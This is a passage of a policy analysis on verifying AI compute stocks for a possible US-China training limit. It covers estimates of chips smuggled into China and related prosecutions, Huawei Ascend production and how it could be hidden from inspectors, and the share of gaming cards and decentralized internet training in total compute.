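The shares use a world stock of 7 million H100e at the end of 2024 for the first row and 20 million at the end of 2025 for the others.

Much of the difference between the estimates comes from the periods they cover and the units they use. The CNAS estimate covers one year, and a chip count doesn't reflect how powerful the chips are. Epoch AI's total is 23 percent higher than ChinaTalk's by number of chips (466,000 against 378,000), but 47 percent higher in H100e, because Epoch AI assumes that about half of the chips smuggled in 2025 were Blackwells, each equivalent to more than two H100s.

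New cases also matter because two companies, Super Micro's unnamed customer and Megaspeed, account for about 252,000 of the 282,000 H100e in the allegations. Epoch AI considers it possible that none of Megaspeed's missing chips reached China.

The rough agreement among the estimates is weaker evidence than it looks, because ChinaTalk's estimate starts from the CNAS figure and half of Epoch AI's uses the CNAS method. The estimates can also change substantially. In October 2023, Grunewald and Fist saw an even chance that a concerted effort would smuggle more than 12,500 chips in 2024, but their later estimate for that year is 11 times as high.

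Customs data offer a more independent check. Epoch AI found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. If the $3.2 billion difference were all H100 servers at about $35,000 per chip, it would amount to about 90,000 H100s. Countries' trade figures often disagree for reasons other than smuggling, and this comparison covers only one route, but the gap suggests that the true total isn't near the bottom of the CNAS range.

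Even if 660,000 H100e were smuggled, not all of that compute would necessarily be hidden. Many of the buyers are probably ordinary companies that wanted faster chips, and their machines may be running in well-known data centers.

### Three prosecutions

The largest case began in March 2026. According to the Justice Department's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*, a Southeast Asian company ordered about $2.5 billion worth of servers from an American manufacturer in 2024 and 2025. Super Micro later acknowledged that it was the manufacturer. Prosecutors allege that false documents named the Southeast Asian company as the end user, and that a logistics firm repacked the servers in unmarked boxes for China. They say that most of the servers went to China, but they give a figure only for a few weeks of April and May 2025, when at least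 $510 million worth, about a fifth of the orders, was diverted.

Prosecutors charged Greg Lui, who owns a computer company near Los Angeles, in October 2026. The Los Angeles Times' *California man's smuggling scheme sent $300 million in AI hardware to China* describes one shipment traced in the indictment. A purchase order lists 27 H100 servers for about $7.6 million, and a packing list gives their destination as Kuala Lumpur. Soon afterward, an alleged co-conspirator emailed a Malaysian official that all 27 had gone to China. Bank records show that Lui's company received more than $176 million in 2024 from two shipping companies in Malaysia.

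Operation Gatekeeper, which prosecutors announced in December 2025, is the best-established case because two defendants, Alan Hsu and his Texas company, pleaded guilty to smuggling. The scheme exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of H100s and H200s, according to the Justice Department's *U.S. Authorities Shut Down Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network*. At $35,000 each, that would be about 4,600 chips. Epoch AI, citing the plea deal, reports that about 1,776 chips reached China, so a scheme's total value can greatly overstate how many chips arrived.

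| Case | What prosecutors say | Latest reported status |
|---|---|---|
| Super Micro | $2.5 billion ordered, at least $510 million diverted | One guilty plea, two defendants only charged |
| Lui | More than $300 million smuggled | Charged, with no plea reported |
| Operation Gatekeeper | At least $160 million exported or attempted | Hsu and his company pleaded guilty, two other men charged |

In the Super Micro case, the contractor Ting-Wei Sun pleaded guilty to four counts on October 8, 2026, according to AsiaOne's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026). Tom's Hardware's *Super Micro smuggling co-conspirator pleads guilty to sending AI chips to China* reports that Yih-Shyan Liaw, a co-founder of Super Micro, denies the charges. The third defendant was a fugitive when prosecutors announced the case. Sun's plea doesn't prove the case against the other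 defendants or show that all $2.5 billion worth of servers went to China. Prosecutors have not charged Super Micro itself.

### Audits that found what they expected

Sellers' records of how many servers Super Micro's customer bought were probably quite accurate. The alleged deception took place during checks that the customer had them. Prosecutors say the defendants filled rented storage space with thousands of non-working dummy servers and used them for an audit by the manufacturer in August 2025 and later for an inspection by the Commerce Department. Before that inspection, Sun and a broker allegedly put serial-number labels on the dummies and their boxes.

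A dummy server can't run a calculation, so if all the real servers were gone, trying to run one on a single server chosen at random would have exposed the swap. Counting the servers or reading their labels would not have exposed it.

Auditors can also check whether a buyer has enough electricity to run the chips. Epoch AI estimates that the $2.5 billion bought about 80,000 chips. At 700 watts each, they would draw at least 56 megawatts, not counting cooling. Prosecutors say the customer had no capacity to store or use that many servers. Before the first large shipment, an auditor could have asked which building would power them.

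For the earlier Malaysian order, according to Grunewald and Fist, the broker rented data-center space to house the genuine chips for some weeks in case Nvidia's staff came to inspect them. Those chips would have passed any identity test, but a second visit a few months later, or continuous monitoring, would have shown that they were gone.

Bloomberg reported, in figures quoted by Epoch AI, that Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips and that Nvidia had cataloged servers holding the equivalent of about 86,000. Megaspeed is a Singapore company under investigation for suspected smuggling. The other 50,000 or so chips are unaccounted stock. Some may have been in storage or at sites that Nvidia didn't visit, and the figures alone don't prove that any went to China.

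The US Commerce Department began looking into Megaspeed in 2024, requested Nvidia's records in May 2025 and inspected the company a month later, according to Business Today's *US launches criminal probe into Megaspeed over suspected semiconductor export violations*. A criminal investigation followed, but by late November 2026 the authorities had announced no charges. Head Topics' *US Adds AI Chip License Rules for Five Nations, Blacklists Megaspeed* reports that Washington put Megaspeed and two subsidiaries on a trade blacklist that month. A regime with a 120-day deadline would have to resolve many such gaps far more quickly.

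### What known cases can't reveal

Investigators can reconstruct a diversion long after the chips have left. In the Lui case, they worked from payments made two years earlier. The Justice Department says phones seized in a 2025 case against two people in California held messages about shipping chips through Malaysia. People in the trade also talk, and reporters for The Information interviewed eight smugglers. A large shipment involves buyers, brokers, banks and freight companies, any of which may keep a record or become an informant.

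These methods work best once someone is a suspect. By November 2026, American authorities had charged 17 defendants in six investigations, according to Business Today. Nobody can tell from those cases how many smugglers went unnoticed. C4ADS (2026), a nonprofit that studies illicit networks, searched six months of government records for diverted chips and concluded that its findings almost certainly understate the total.

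Epoch AI based its 25 percent detection rate on studies of other crimes, not on measurements of smuggling. Those studies suggest that authorities detect about 25 percent of tax evasion and 33 percent of corporate fraud. Chip smuggling could be easier to detect because chips have serial numbers, or harder because American officials can do little inside China.

Serial numbers could be used to measure directly what share of smuggled chips the known cases cover. If inspectors in China checked 500 smuggled chips at random and found that 100 had serial numbers from known cases, that would suggest that the known cases cover about 20 percent of the total. This would require lists of serial numbers from each case and a fair sample of smuggled chips. Nobody outside China has such a sample.

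### Nvidia's argument about unsupported chips

The AP reported that Nvidia responded to the Super Micro charges by calling diversion "a losing proposition across the board", because Nvidia gives diverted systems no service or support. If Nvidia is right, smuggled chips are less dangerous than one would expect from their number.

Smuggled chips are harder to maintain than chips with the maker's support. Large clusters break down often, and a smuggler's customer can't return failed boards under warranty or call the maker's engineers about network problems. Chinese developers also rent supported machines abroad. Citing the White House, policy researcher Ryan Fedasiuk told Hindustan Times that Moonshot, a Chinese AI company, had trained its Kimi K3 model on Nvidia servers in Thailand (*US curbs open up to scrutiny key pathway Chinese AI labs use*). Developers may rent abroad because smuggled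 chips are a poor substitute, or only because there aren't enough of them.

The prices, however, suggest that buyers can run these chips, since companies would be unlikely to pay extra for hardware they couldn't use. In two deals that Epoch AI lists, buyers paid $103 million for chips that cost about $50 million from the maker, and $230 million for chips that cost $180 million. Engadget's *$1 billion of NVIDIA AI chips were reportedly sold in China* summarizes a Financial Times investigation that found data-center operators, middlemen and ready-built racks serving this market, so some of the missing support seems to be for sale in China.

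An owner without a warranty can buy spare chips instead. At the 5 percent annual failure rate assumed earlier, an owner of 10,000 chips would lose about 1,400 in three years. A government could afford the 17 percent more chips needed at the start to cover those losses, though they would be expensive.

Nvidia's argument is weaker still for a regime meant to prevent even a single banned run. A cluster of 1,000 H100s could finish one in 12 days, and at that failure rate only one or two chips would fail in that time. Setting up the cluster would take skill, but China has plenty of engineers who know Nvidia's hardware. Lack of support is probably less of a problem for a short secret project than for a large commercial service on smuggled chips, whose costs it would raise.

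### New licenses for transit countries

Malaysia and Singapore were convenient places to send chips partly because sellers needed no license to ship there. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that since November 19, 2026, exporters have needed licenses to send advanced AI chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. Shipments to qualifying companies headquartered in the United States are exempt, but the exporter must report them.

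The same rule covers chips that Chinese companies use without owning. Exporters need a license if they know the chips will go to a data center that provides more than a set amount of computing power to companies based in China or certain other countries. The limit is equivalent to about 750 H100s, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). Malaysia's trade minister has said that data centers there will have to disclose their GPU imports and power use.

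The rule would help an inventory most through paperwork, because license applications and Malaysian disclosures would give investigators records of the same chips from two governments. Neither record would cover chips that passed through these countries before the rule. Smugglers can also move to other countries, and Fedasiuk says the rule leaves out some markets that Washington may want to examine later.

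### Legal sales, amnesties and the incentive to hide

Smuggling depends on what buyers can get legally. The Financial Times' $1 billion estimate covers the three months after the US restricted the H20 in April 2025. Epoch AI notes that gray-market demand appeared to fall when the restriction ended in July, though it may have recovered after China itself limited H20 imports.

The US has since allowed more legal chip sales to China. In January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced a presumption of denial for certain chips with case-by-case review. From December 2025 through May 2026 officials approved nearly 900,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese companies, according to House committee figures cited by Head Topics. If most were H200s and all of them shipped, they would exceed Epoch AI's middle estimate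 for everything smuggled through 2025.

A legal sale leaves a record of the license, the invoice and the buyer's name, so chips sold legally would be much easier to find than smuggled ones. But legal sales also add to the computing power in China, which the export controls were meant to limit. They don't remove the reasons to smuggle, either. A B200 has more than twice the arithmetic speed of an H200, and a government that wants untraceable chips would still avoid the legal channel.

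An amnesty would help account for chips that have already been smuggled. Suppose a Chinese company holds 2,000 smuggled H100s worth $50 million and thinks inspectors have a 30 percent chance of finding them. If declaring the chips means losing them, the company does better by staying silent. If it can declare them and keep using them under monitoring, staying silent risks $50 million and gains only secrecy. An ordinary business would probably declare, but a project planning a banned training run would not, because it needs the secrecy. An amnesty would therefore reduce the number of unaccounted chips more than it reduced the compute hidden for banned training. It would still help inspectors by leaving them fewer owners to investigate who have no such plans.

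Selling controlled chips is legal inside China, so owners there may worry less about prosecution than about losing the hardware or exposing a supplier. An amnesty would have to protect them from both, and some owners might also want payment for surrendering chips. It would need a cutoff date in the past, because buyers who expected forgiveness would otherwise rush to smuggle in more chips before the regime began.

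In return, owners could give each chip's serial number and the seller's name. Investigators could then check how many of those numbers they already had from known cases. That fraction would probably overstate the share of chips they had detected, because owners whose suppliers were already under investigation would be the most likely to come forward.

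## Chips made in domestic plants outside foreign sales records

A smuggled H100 still has a serial number in Nvidia's records, but a chip designed, made and installed by Chinese companies may not appear in any foreign company's records. The Chinese government has power over the chip's designer, its manufacturer and the data center operator. If it told all three to leave a batch of chips out of their records, comparing those records would not reveal the omission.

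Most AI chips made in Chinese plants are Huawei's Ascends. SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker, makes processors for them, as it does for several smaller Chinese designers. Huawei doesn't disclose exact sales figures, so Epoch AI combines outside analysts' estimates.

### How many chips Chinese companies have made

*Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025), from the research firm SemiAnalysis, puts Huawei's shipments of Ascend chips at 507,000 in 2024 and 805,000 in 2025. Epoch AI has a similar figure for 2025 and expects 1.5 million in 2026, or 880,000 H100 equivalents.

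That forecast may be high, because Huawei would have to ship about 930,000 in the second half of the year to reach it. The market research firm IDC counted 572,000 in the first half, according to Baptista and Pan in *Nvidias China AI-chip share falls as Huawei closes gap, report finds*.

Bloomberg's sources described a smaller plan of up to 1.6 million dies, according to IEEE ComSoc's *Huawei to Double Output of Ascend AI chips in 2026*. Huawei's 910C and 950 chips each contain two dies, the pieces of silicon that do the arithmetic, so 1.6 million would be enough for at most 800,000 chips, about half of Epoch AI's figure. MEXC News' *Huawei’s aggressive AI chip target threatens Nvidia’s market dominance* reports that the 1.6 million includes dies in stock and already allows for expected failures. For 2025, Bloomberg's figures imply about 300,000 910Cs, while Patel and colleagues estimate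 653,000.

The other designers are much smaller. Baptista and Pan report that Alibaba's T-Head, Cambricon, Baidu's Kunlunxin and Hygon together had 19 percent of the Chinese market in the first half of 2026, or about 380,000 chips. Cambricon accounted for roughly 100,000 of these, well behind the target in Tom's Hardware's *Cambricon targets 500000 AI chips in 2026*.

ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese designers had supplied a total of about 904,000 H100e, mostly by the end of 2025, with a 90 percent range of 560,000 to 1.1 million. Huawei accounts for 700,000 of that total. Adding Epoch AI's forecast for Huawei would bring the total to about 1.8 million H100e by the end of 2026, excluding the other designers' output that year.

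A ChinaTalk reader pointed to a possible check, a Chinese government speech that put the country's AI computing power at 1,590,000 petaFLOP per second at the end of 2025. If that refers to 16-bit numbers, it equals 1.6 million H100e, close to the 1.8 million total of ChinaTalk's estimates for legal imports, smuggled chips and domestic chips. However, officials may have counted different chips or used a different measure of speed.

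### Dies from Taiwan and memory from South Korea

Many Ascend chips contain foreign parts. Engineers who took the 910C apart found dies from TSMC and memory from Samsung or SK Hynix. According to Epoch AI, Huawei got around export controls in 2024 by buying about $500 million worth of TSMC wafers through an intermediary, Sophgo. Patel and colleagues estimate that Huawei received more than 2.9 million dies.

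That would have been enough for every Ascend shipped in 2024 and 2025. If nearly all the 2024 chips were 910Bs, which use one die each, the two years' shipments required about 2 million dies, or 2.5 million if a fifth of the chips failed during packaging. The shipments therefore give almost no information about how many good dies SMIC made.

Patel and colleagues expected SMIC to make about 2.5 million dies in 2025, enough for 1 million 910Cs and almost 500,000 910Bs. If their estimates for both SMIC and TSMC were right, Huawei could have ended the year with nearly 3 million spare dies. A count of finished accelerators would miss these, though Huawei could turn them into more than a million 910Cs if it found enough memory. Epoch AI assumes instead that Huawei will use up its stockpile in 2026.

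Memory has been the tighter limit. Chinese companies bought about 13 million stacks of HBM before American controls took effect at the end of 2024. Samsung alone shipped 7 million of them in the month between the announcement and the deadline, according to Patel and colleagues. A 910C needs eight stacks and a 910B needs four. Epoch AI estimates what was left at the start of 2026 with a calculation much like a nuclear material balance:

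- Huawei received 80 percent of the stacks, or 10.4 million.
- It used about 7.6 million to make 300,000 910Bs and 610,000 910Cs, including stacks lost when packaging failed.
- The remaining 2.8 million were enough for about 280,000 more 910Cs.

The estimate depends heavily on the share of chips that survive packaging, which Epoch AI assumes is 80 percent. At 90 percent, the leftover memory would be enough for about 410,000 chips, and at 70 percent for only 150,000.

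Epoch AI's forecast for 2026 divides Huawei's chips by where their memory comes from:

| Chip | Source of memory | Units in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 950PR | Ordinary memory, probably Chinese | 750,000 |
| 910C | Stockpiled HBM and HBM smuggled in 2025 | 430,000 |
| 950DT | Chinese HBM | 240,000 |
| 950DT | Smuggled HBM | 80,000 |

The smuggling figures come from unusual jumps in two distributors' revenue, and Epoch AI calls them highly speculative. The Chinese HBM is also in doubt. In late November, *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM* (Downing, 2026) reported that no Chinese maker was producing HBM in volume yet and that Huawei had not named its supplier. Either Huawei made fewer 950DTs than Epoch AI expects, or it found memory that outsiders don't know about.

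Judging by prices, memory was still scarce. Huawei raised the 950DT's indicated price to more than 250,000 yuan ($37,255), up 20 to 50 percent in two months, according to China Economic Review's *Chinese chipmakers raise prices as memory shortage hits* (2026).

### From wafers to chips

Inspectors could estimate SMIC's past output from what went into its plants, as nuclear archaeology does for enriched uranium. A plant prints many dies on each wafer, a thin disk of silicon, and then cuts them apart:

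*chips = wafers per month × months × dies per wafer × die yield × packaging yield ÷ dies per chip*

Die yield is the share of dies that work. Packaging yield is the share of chips that still work after the plant joins the dies to the memory. The memory supply sets a separate limit:

*most chips with HBM = HBM stacks available × packaging yield ÷ stacks per chip*

The two dies in an Ascend 950 measure about 400 square millimeters each. A standard 300-millimeter wafer holds roughly 143 whole dies of this size.

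Large dies have lower yields because each is more likely to contain a defect. If defects are spread at random:

*die yield = e<sup>−(defects per cm² × die area in cm²)</sup>*

Epoch AI gives the example of a 137-square-millimeter phone processor with an assumed yield of 70 percent. That implies 0.26 defects per square centimeter, which would give a 950 die a yield of about 35 percent.

The number of wafers is even less certain. Patel and colleagues put SMIC's advanced capacity at 45,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025 and called that conservative. But Reuters' *Top Chinese chipmakers plan to boost advanced chip output, Nikkei reports* (2026) puts China's output of fairly advanced chips at under 20,000 wafers, presumably per month. The difference between capacity and output probably doesn't explain the whole gap. Neither figure separates wafers used for Ascends from those used for phone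 chips.

If 5,000 wafers a month go to Ascend 950s, a year's production is 60,000 wafers, which hold 8.6 million dies. About 3 million of those dies work. Each chip uses two, and a fifth of the chips fail in packaging, which leaves 1.2 million working chips. The table repeats the calculation with lower and higher assumptions.

| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wafers per month for Ascends | 3,000 | 5,000 | 15,000 |
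| Die yield | 20% | 35% | 50% |
| Packaging yield | 70% | 80% | 90% |
| Chips per year, before the memory limit | 360,000 | 1.2 million | 5.8 million |
| H100e per year | 180,000 | 600,000 | 2.9 million |

The high estimate is 16 times the low one. The number of wafers accounts for a factor of 5, die yield for 2.5 and packaging for 1.3. All three are unlikely to be at the same extreme, so the realistic range is narrower.

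The memory limit lowers the high figure only for chips that use HBM. By Epoch AI's estimates, Huawei has enough HBM for 320,000 950DTs in 2026, however many dies SMIC makes. The limit doesn't apply to the 950PR, which uses the same dies with slower memory (1.6 terabytes per second instead of 4). Both chips have about half an H100's arithmetic speed. Memory records would therefore narrow the estimated number of Huawei's best chips more than the estimate of its total in H100e.

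SMIC takes about eight months to turn a blank wafer into a finished Ascend chip, compared with about three months for similar production at TSMC, according to JP Morgan estimates in Tom's Hardware's *Huawei expects 12 billion in AI chip revenue this year*. At 5,000 wafers a month, the plants would hold 40,000 unfinished wafers. Inspectors would have to count these too, because they could become 800,000 chips.

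These uncertainties will matter more if a regime starts late. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce about 1 million H100e in 2028 if it has only Chinese HBM. Under optimistic assumptions about Chinese memory plants, Huawei could make 12 to 18 million in 2030. A 10 percent error in estimating that 2030 output would exceed Huawei's entire output for 2026.

### Evidence that could narrow the range

Inspectors with access to the plants and their suppliers could replace many of these assumptions with records.

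| Evidence | What it helps measure | How a government could falsify it | What might expose that |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imports and servicing of chipmaking machines | The most wafers a plant could make | Buy through shell companies or claim that the machines make older products | Makers' service logs and spare-parts sales |
| Purchases of blank wafers and chemicals | Wafers started | Use an unreported domestic supplier | Electricity, water and waste records |
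| Memory deliveries | Chips with HBM | Import memory attached to dummy chips | Korean makers' records and sampled chips |
| Factory logs | Wafers finished and dies that work | Alter the logs or understate yield | Test-machine data and scrapped dies |
| Teardowns | Where the parts came from | Offer only selected chips | Random choice by inspectors |
| Inspectors at the plant | Output after they arrive | Divert wafers before testing or run a second line | Cameras, wafer counts and surprise visits |

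Understating yield may be the easiest way to hide production, because low yields are believable at SMIC. If the real yield were 35 percent and the plant reported 25 percent, it could hide about 860,000 good dies a year in the middle case. Those would make about 340,000 chips, or 170,000 H100e.

To check a reported yield, inspectors could ask for the failed dies and retest a random sample. They could also compare yields for different products from the same production line. If phone processors of 137 square millimeters had a yield of 70 percent, a reported yield of 25 percent for the 950's dies would look suspiciously low. A difference wouldn't prove fraud, though, since some designs can tolerate defects that would ruin others.

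Inspectors can use machine makers' records to set an upper limit on a plant's output. Suppose a plant has ten lithography machines, which print the circuits. If each can print 3,000 layers a day and every wafer needs 60 printed layers, the plant can't make more than 15,000 wafers in a 30-day month. But this limit is reliable only if inspectors know about every machine. Patel and colleagues say that Huawei's network spent $7.3 billion on chipmaking equipment in 2024 and included a growing number of shell companies. A maker's records may name the shell company without showing where the machine went.

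Teardowns would be more useful if inspectors also had TSMC's delivery records. Suppose 60 percent of the dies in 400 randomly chosen Ascends came from TSMC, and Huawei had used all 2.9 million of its TSMC dies. With a fifth of them lost in packaging, 2.3 million would be in working chips:

*total dies in working chips = 2.3 million ÷ 0.6 = 3.9 million*

Sampling error alone would give a range of about 3.6 to 4.2 million. However, a government could hide the chips with SMIC dies. The sample would then contain too many TSMC dies, and the calculated total would be too low. The method works best for chips in buildings that inspectors can already enter.

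Scher and Thiergart also recommend interviews and whistleblower programs for checking claims about chip production. Engineers who know a production line's real yield could contradict its logs. A government could coach them before an interview or punish them afterward, so they would need a safe way to report.

### Whether a secret plant is plausible

On the middle assumptions above, one wafer makes 20 working Ascend 950s, or about 10 H100e. A cluster of 10,000 H100e would need 1,000 wafers, about six days of the assumed Ascend production. If fitted with HBM, its chips would use about 100,000 stacks, less than 1 percent of what Chinese companies stockpiled. So a memory shortage that limits Huawei's national output might not prevent one hidden cluster.

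The government could get those wafers without a secret plant by taking them from a known plant and recording them as scrap. If SMIC made 45,000 advanced wafers a month, 1,000 wafers would be about 0.2 percent of a year's production. Inspectors could count new wafers to within 0.2 percent, but they probably couldn't reconstruct several years of old production that accurately.

A wholly secret plant would be much harder to build. It would need clean rooms, very pure water, a steady power supply and hundreds of specialized machines. Even a plant making 100 wafers a month would need at least one of almost every type of machine. Export controls keep the most advanced lithography machines out of China, and Epoch AI doesn't expect Chinese equivalents until after 2030. Patel and colleagues note that China can buy an older ASML model capable of making 7-nanometer chips, the class that includes the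 Ascend. A secret plant could use these older machines, but whoever sold and serviced them might notice that some were missing from the declared plants.

Chinese lithography machines could make foreign sales records less useful. Shanghai Micro Electronics Equipment said in November 2026 that several of its machines had run for long periods on domestic production lines, according to Global Times' *SMIC’s Q3 net profit more than doubles*. The claim is the company's own, reported by a state-run newspaper. The model on display was a "dry" machine, a type that plants generally use for layers with coarser features.

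A secret plant would also be hard to staff. Raising yields takes engineers who have spent years on similar production lines, and Patel and colleagues say SMIC already has its best people working on this. Moving a few hundred of them there would slow the known plants, and their coworkers would notice they were gone.

A plant with a hidden owner is more plausible than a plant nobody knows about. Patel and colleagues believe that Huawei owns and operates several plants through other companies, and they cite reports that these plants' combined output could exceed SMIC's in 2026. Outside analysts have identified the sites, which suggests that large plants are hard to conceal. Inspectors who know where a plant is still have to find out how many wafers it has made.

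### American chips that China could not count

China would want similar assurance about American chips that never go on sale. Google, for example, uses many of its TPUs in its own data centers and, as Epoch AI notes, doesn't disclose how many TPUs there are. In early 2026, Epoch AI raised its estimate for Google by nearly as much as ChinaTalk's estimate for all the chips Chinese designers had supplied. Beijing could also suspect that American military or intelligence agencies had ordered chips under secret contracts.

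TSMC and Broadcom have records of TPU production, but China may not trust an American company and a Taiwanese one. Both sides might find Korean memory records easier to trust, since Korean companies have sold HBM to Chinese as well as American customers. Inspectors could compare memory deliveries with the number of TPUs declared, as they would with Ascends.

Scher and Thiergart treat verification as mutual between the United States and China. If American inspectors could examine SMIC's yields, Chinese inspectors would probably ask for the same access at TSMC. Taiwan, whose government Beijing doesn't recognize, would have to consent, and TSMC's logs contain trade secrets about its customers' designs. The United States and China might instead let inspectors from other countries examine the logs and report only the numbers of wafers and working dies for each AI chip.

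## Gaming cards and other consumer hardware

Inspectors can narrow their estimates of how many Ascends or TPUs exist because a few plants make them and fairly few organizations run them. Gaming cards also come from a few plants, but they end up in tens of millions of homes.

### How many cards there are

Jon Peddie Research, a market research firm, estimates how many desktop graphics cards the industry ships each quarter. It estimates 12.5 million for April to June 2026 in *Q2’26 PC graphics AIB shipments increased 10% from last quarter*. Together with the firm's earlier figures, reported by TechPowerUp, GfxSpeak's *JPR releases its Q1’26 AIB report* and others, this gives totals of about 35 million cards in 2024, 44 million in 2025 and 24 million in the first half of 2026.

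That is about 41 million a year. If a card stays in use for five years, roughly 200 million are in service. Peddie's forecast of 193 million for 2030 is close to that, but the firm's forecasts have changed a lot. In late 2024 it expected 119 million cards in 2028, according to TechPowerUp. Just over a year later, *Q4’25 PC graphics AIB shipments decreased -4.4% from last quarter* forecast 172 million.

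These figures leave out laptops and consoles. They also count shipments rather than sales, so some of the cards are still in shops and warehouses. PC Gamer's *The latest market data shows GPU shipments are holding up for now* (2026) makes this distinction.

The share of cards that can do useful AI work is a guess. It depends largely on memory, and many cards have only 8 gigabytes. Most are also much slower than the RTX 5090, which counts as 0.21 H100e. The mid-range RTX 5070 counts as about 0.06 H100e.

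| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cards in service | 150 million | 200 million | 250 million |
| Share fit for AI work | 15% | 30% | 50% |
| Average H100e per fit card | 0.05 | 0.07 | 0.10 |
| Total H100e | 1.1 million | 4.2 million | 12.5 million |

The middle total is about a fifth of the 20 million H100e of accelerators sold by the end of 2025, and about a tenth of the 40 million that may have been sold by September 2026. The average card may be getting faster, since Peddie reports that sales of high-end cards jumped in the second quarter of 2026 despite rising prices.

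### Why the total overstates the danger

Even the best gaming card is a poor substitute for an H100 in a large training run.

| | RTX 5090 | H100 |
|---|---|---|
| 16-bit operations per second | 210 trillion | 989 trillion |
| Memory | 32 GB | 80 GB |
| Memory bandwidth | 1.8 TB per second | 3.35 TB per second |
| Fastest link to other chips in the server | 128 GB per second | 900 GB per second |
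| Maximum power | 575 watts | 700 watts |

If training takes 16 bytes of memory per parameter, one RTX 5090 can hold a model with 2 billion parameters and one H100 can hold a model with 5 billion. DeepSeek's V3 has 671 billion parameters, so training it would require at least 336 RTX 5090s or 135 H100s. Using the gaming cards would mean passing data among more than twice as many chips, over links a seventh as fast.

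Gaming cards also use far more electricity than H100s for the same amount of arithmetic. Matching one H100 takes 4.7 RTX 5090s, which draw 2.7 kilowatts. If the 60 million useful cards in the middle estimate drew 250 watts each, they would need 15 gigawatts, not counting the computers around them. H100s with the same total speed would draw about 3 gigawatts.

Using more chips also means more breakdowns. While training Llama 3.1, Meta had one hardware failure for every 50,000 hours of H100 use, according to *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026). At that rate, a cluster of 10,000 H100s would have a failure every five hours, and the 47,000 RTX 5090s needed to match it would have one about every hour. Gaming cards may well be less reliable than H100s, and those in people's homes would also drop out whenever somebody wanted to play a game.

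### One buyer with many cards

Several of these problems become manageable if one organization buys the cards and puts them in racks. It can install fast network equipment, cool the cards properly and keep spares.

In October 2023, the United States restricted exports to China of the RTX 4090, then Nvidia's best gaming card. Within months, news outlets reported that Chinese workshops were taking these cards apart and moving the processor and memory onto slimmer boards, with coolers suited to a crowded server. Some later sold versions with 48 gigabytes of memory instead of 24. It is unclear how many cards they converted, but the trade suggests that refitting is profitable when buyers can't get enough accelerators, and an exclusive regime would create the same kind of shortage.

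Gaming cards can also be cheap for their speed. At the RTX 5090's launch price of about $2,000, enough cards to match an H100 cost $9,400, a third of an H100's 2024 price. Prices have risen since, and the buyer would still pay for servers and more electricity.

A cluster of 1,000 H100e would need about 4,700 RTX 5090s. If the slower links halved its efficiency, a run of 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP would take 24 days instead of 12. Those cards are less than 0.04 percent of one quarter's shipments, so market totals wouldn't show their disappearance, but a distributor would probably notice a single order of that size.

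The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would cover such a cluster, because its definition of AI chips can include hardware that was designed for other uses but can be effectively repurposed. It is less clear how the memory limit applies. Read literally, it covers anyone with 41 RTX 5090s. But Rahman, who works at MIRI and recommended the limit, meant it for HBM and expects rendering farms with ordinary graphics memory to fall below it. On that reading, an owner could have 75 RTX 5090s before the limit on speed applied. A treaty would have to specify whether the memory limit counts only HBM.

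### Many owners training over the internet

*Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) distinguishes companies that spread a training run over several of their own sites from communities that train a model together over the internet. Gaming cards matter mainly for these communities.

In ordinary training, each group of chips holds a copy of the model and works on different data. The groups each calculate a small adjustment to every parameter, average their adjustments and repeat. Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare* notes that chips exchange these adjustments several times a second. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) calculates that one exchange for a model the size of V3 would take about eight days over a home connection that uploads 60 megabits a second, and the whole run would take 5,000 years.

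Newer methods exchange data less often and send less each time. Each participant trains alone for many steps and then sends only the total change since the last exchange. Participants can also send just the largest changes, rounded to a few bits, and save the remainder for later. The savings multiply:

*reduction in traffic = steps between exchanges × compression*

*Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest public run of this kind. Participants trained for 30 steps between exchanges and compressed each update more than 146-fold, which together cut traffic about 4,400-fold.

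The copies diverge while they train separately, which wastes computation. Going from one participant to eight reduces performance as much as cutting the training computation by a factor of 1.5. Epoch AI extrapolates that 10,000 participants would need about six times as much computation as a single site. A model too large for one home card can be split so that each participant holds only some of its layers. Pluralis Research, a company that builds such networks, has trained a 7.5-billion-parameter model with volunteers.

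| Model | Parameters | Training FLOP | Hardware |
|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 (2024) | 10 billion | 6 × 10<sup>22</sup> | Up to 112 H100s |
| Consilience (2025) | 40 billion | about 3 × 10<sup>23</sup> | Machines of approved participants |
| Covenant-72B (2026) | 72 billion | 4.8 × 10<sup>23</sup> | At least eight B200s per participant |
| DeepSeek V3, for comparison | 671 billion | 3.3 × 10<sup>24</sup> | H800s in a data center |

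Covenant-72B is well behind the frontier. Rahman cites an estimate that training OpenAI's GPT-5 took about 140 times as much computation. Epoch AI estimates that the largest training runs conducted over the internet before Covenant-72B used about a thousandth of the computation behind models such as xAI's Grok 4. On a broad exam-style test, Covenant-72B scored 67.1 percent, slightly ahead of the 65.6 percent for Llama 2 70B, which Meta released in 2023.

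A fixed limit on training compute would leave a smaller margin. Scher and colleagues would ban training at 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, and Covenant-72B used nearly half of that. Epoch AI finds that the largest training runs over the internet have grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, doubling in less than three months.

But Covenant-72B is weak evidence about gaming cards, since every participant's eight B200s would already have exceeded the threshold for declaring a cluster.

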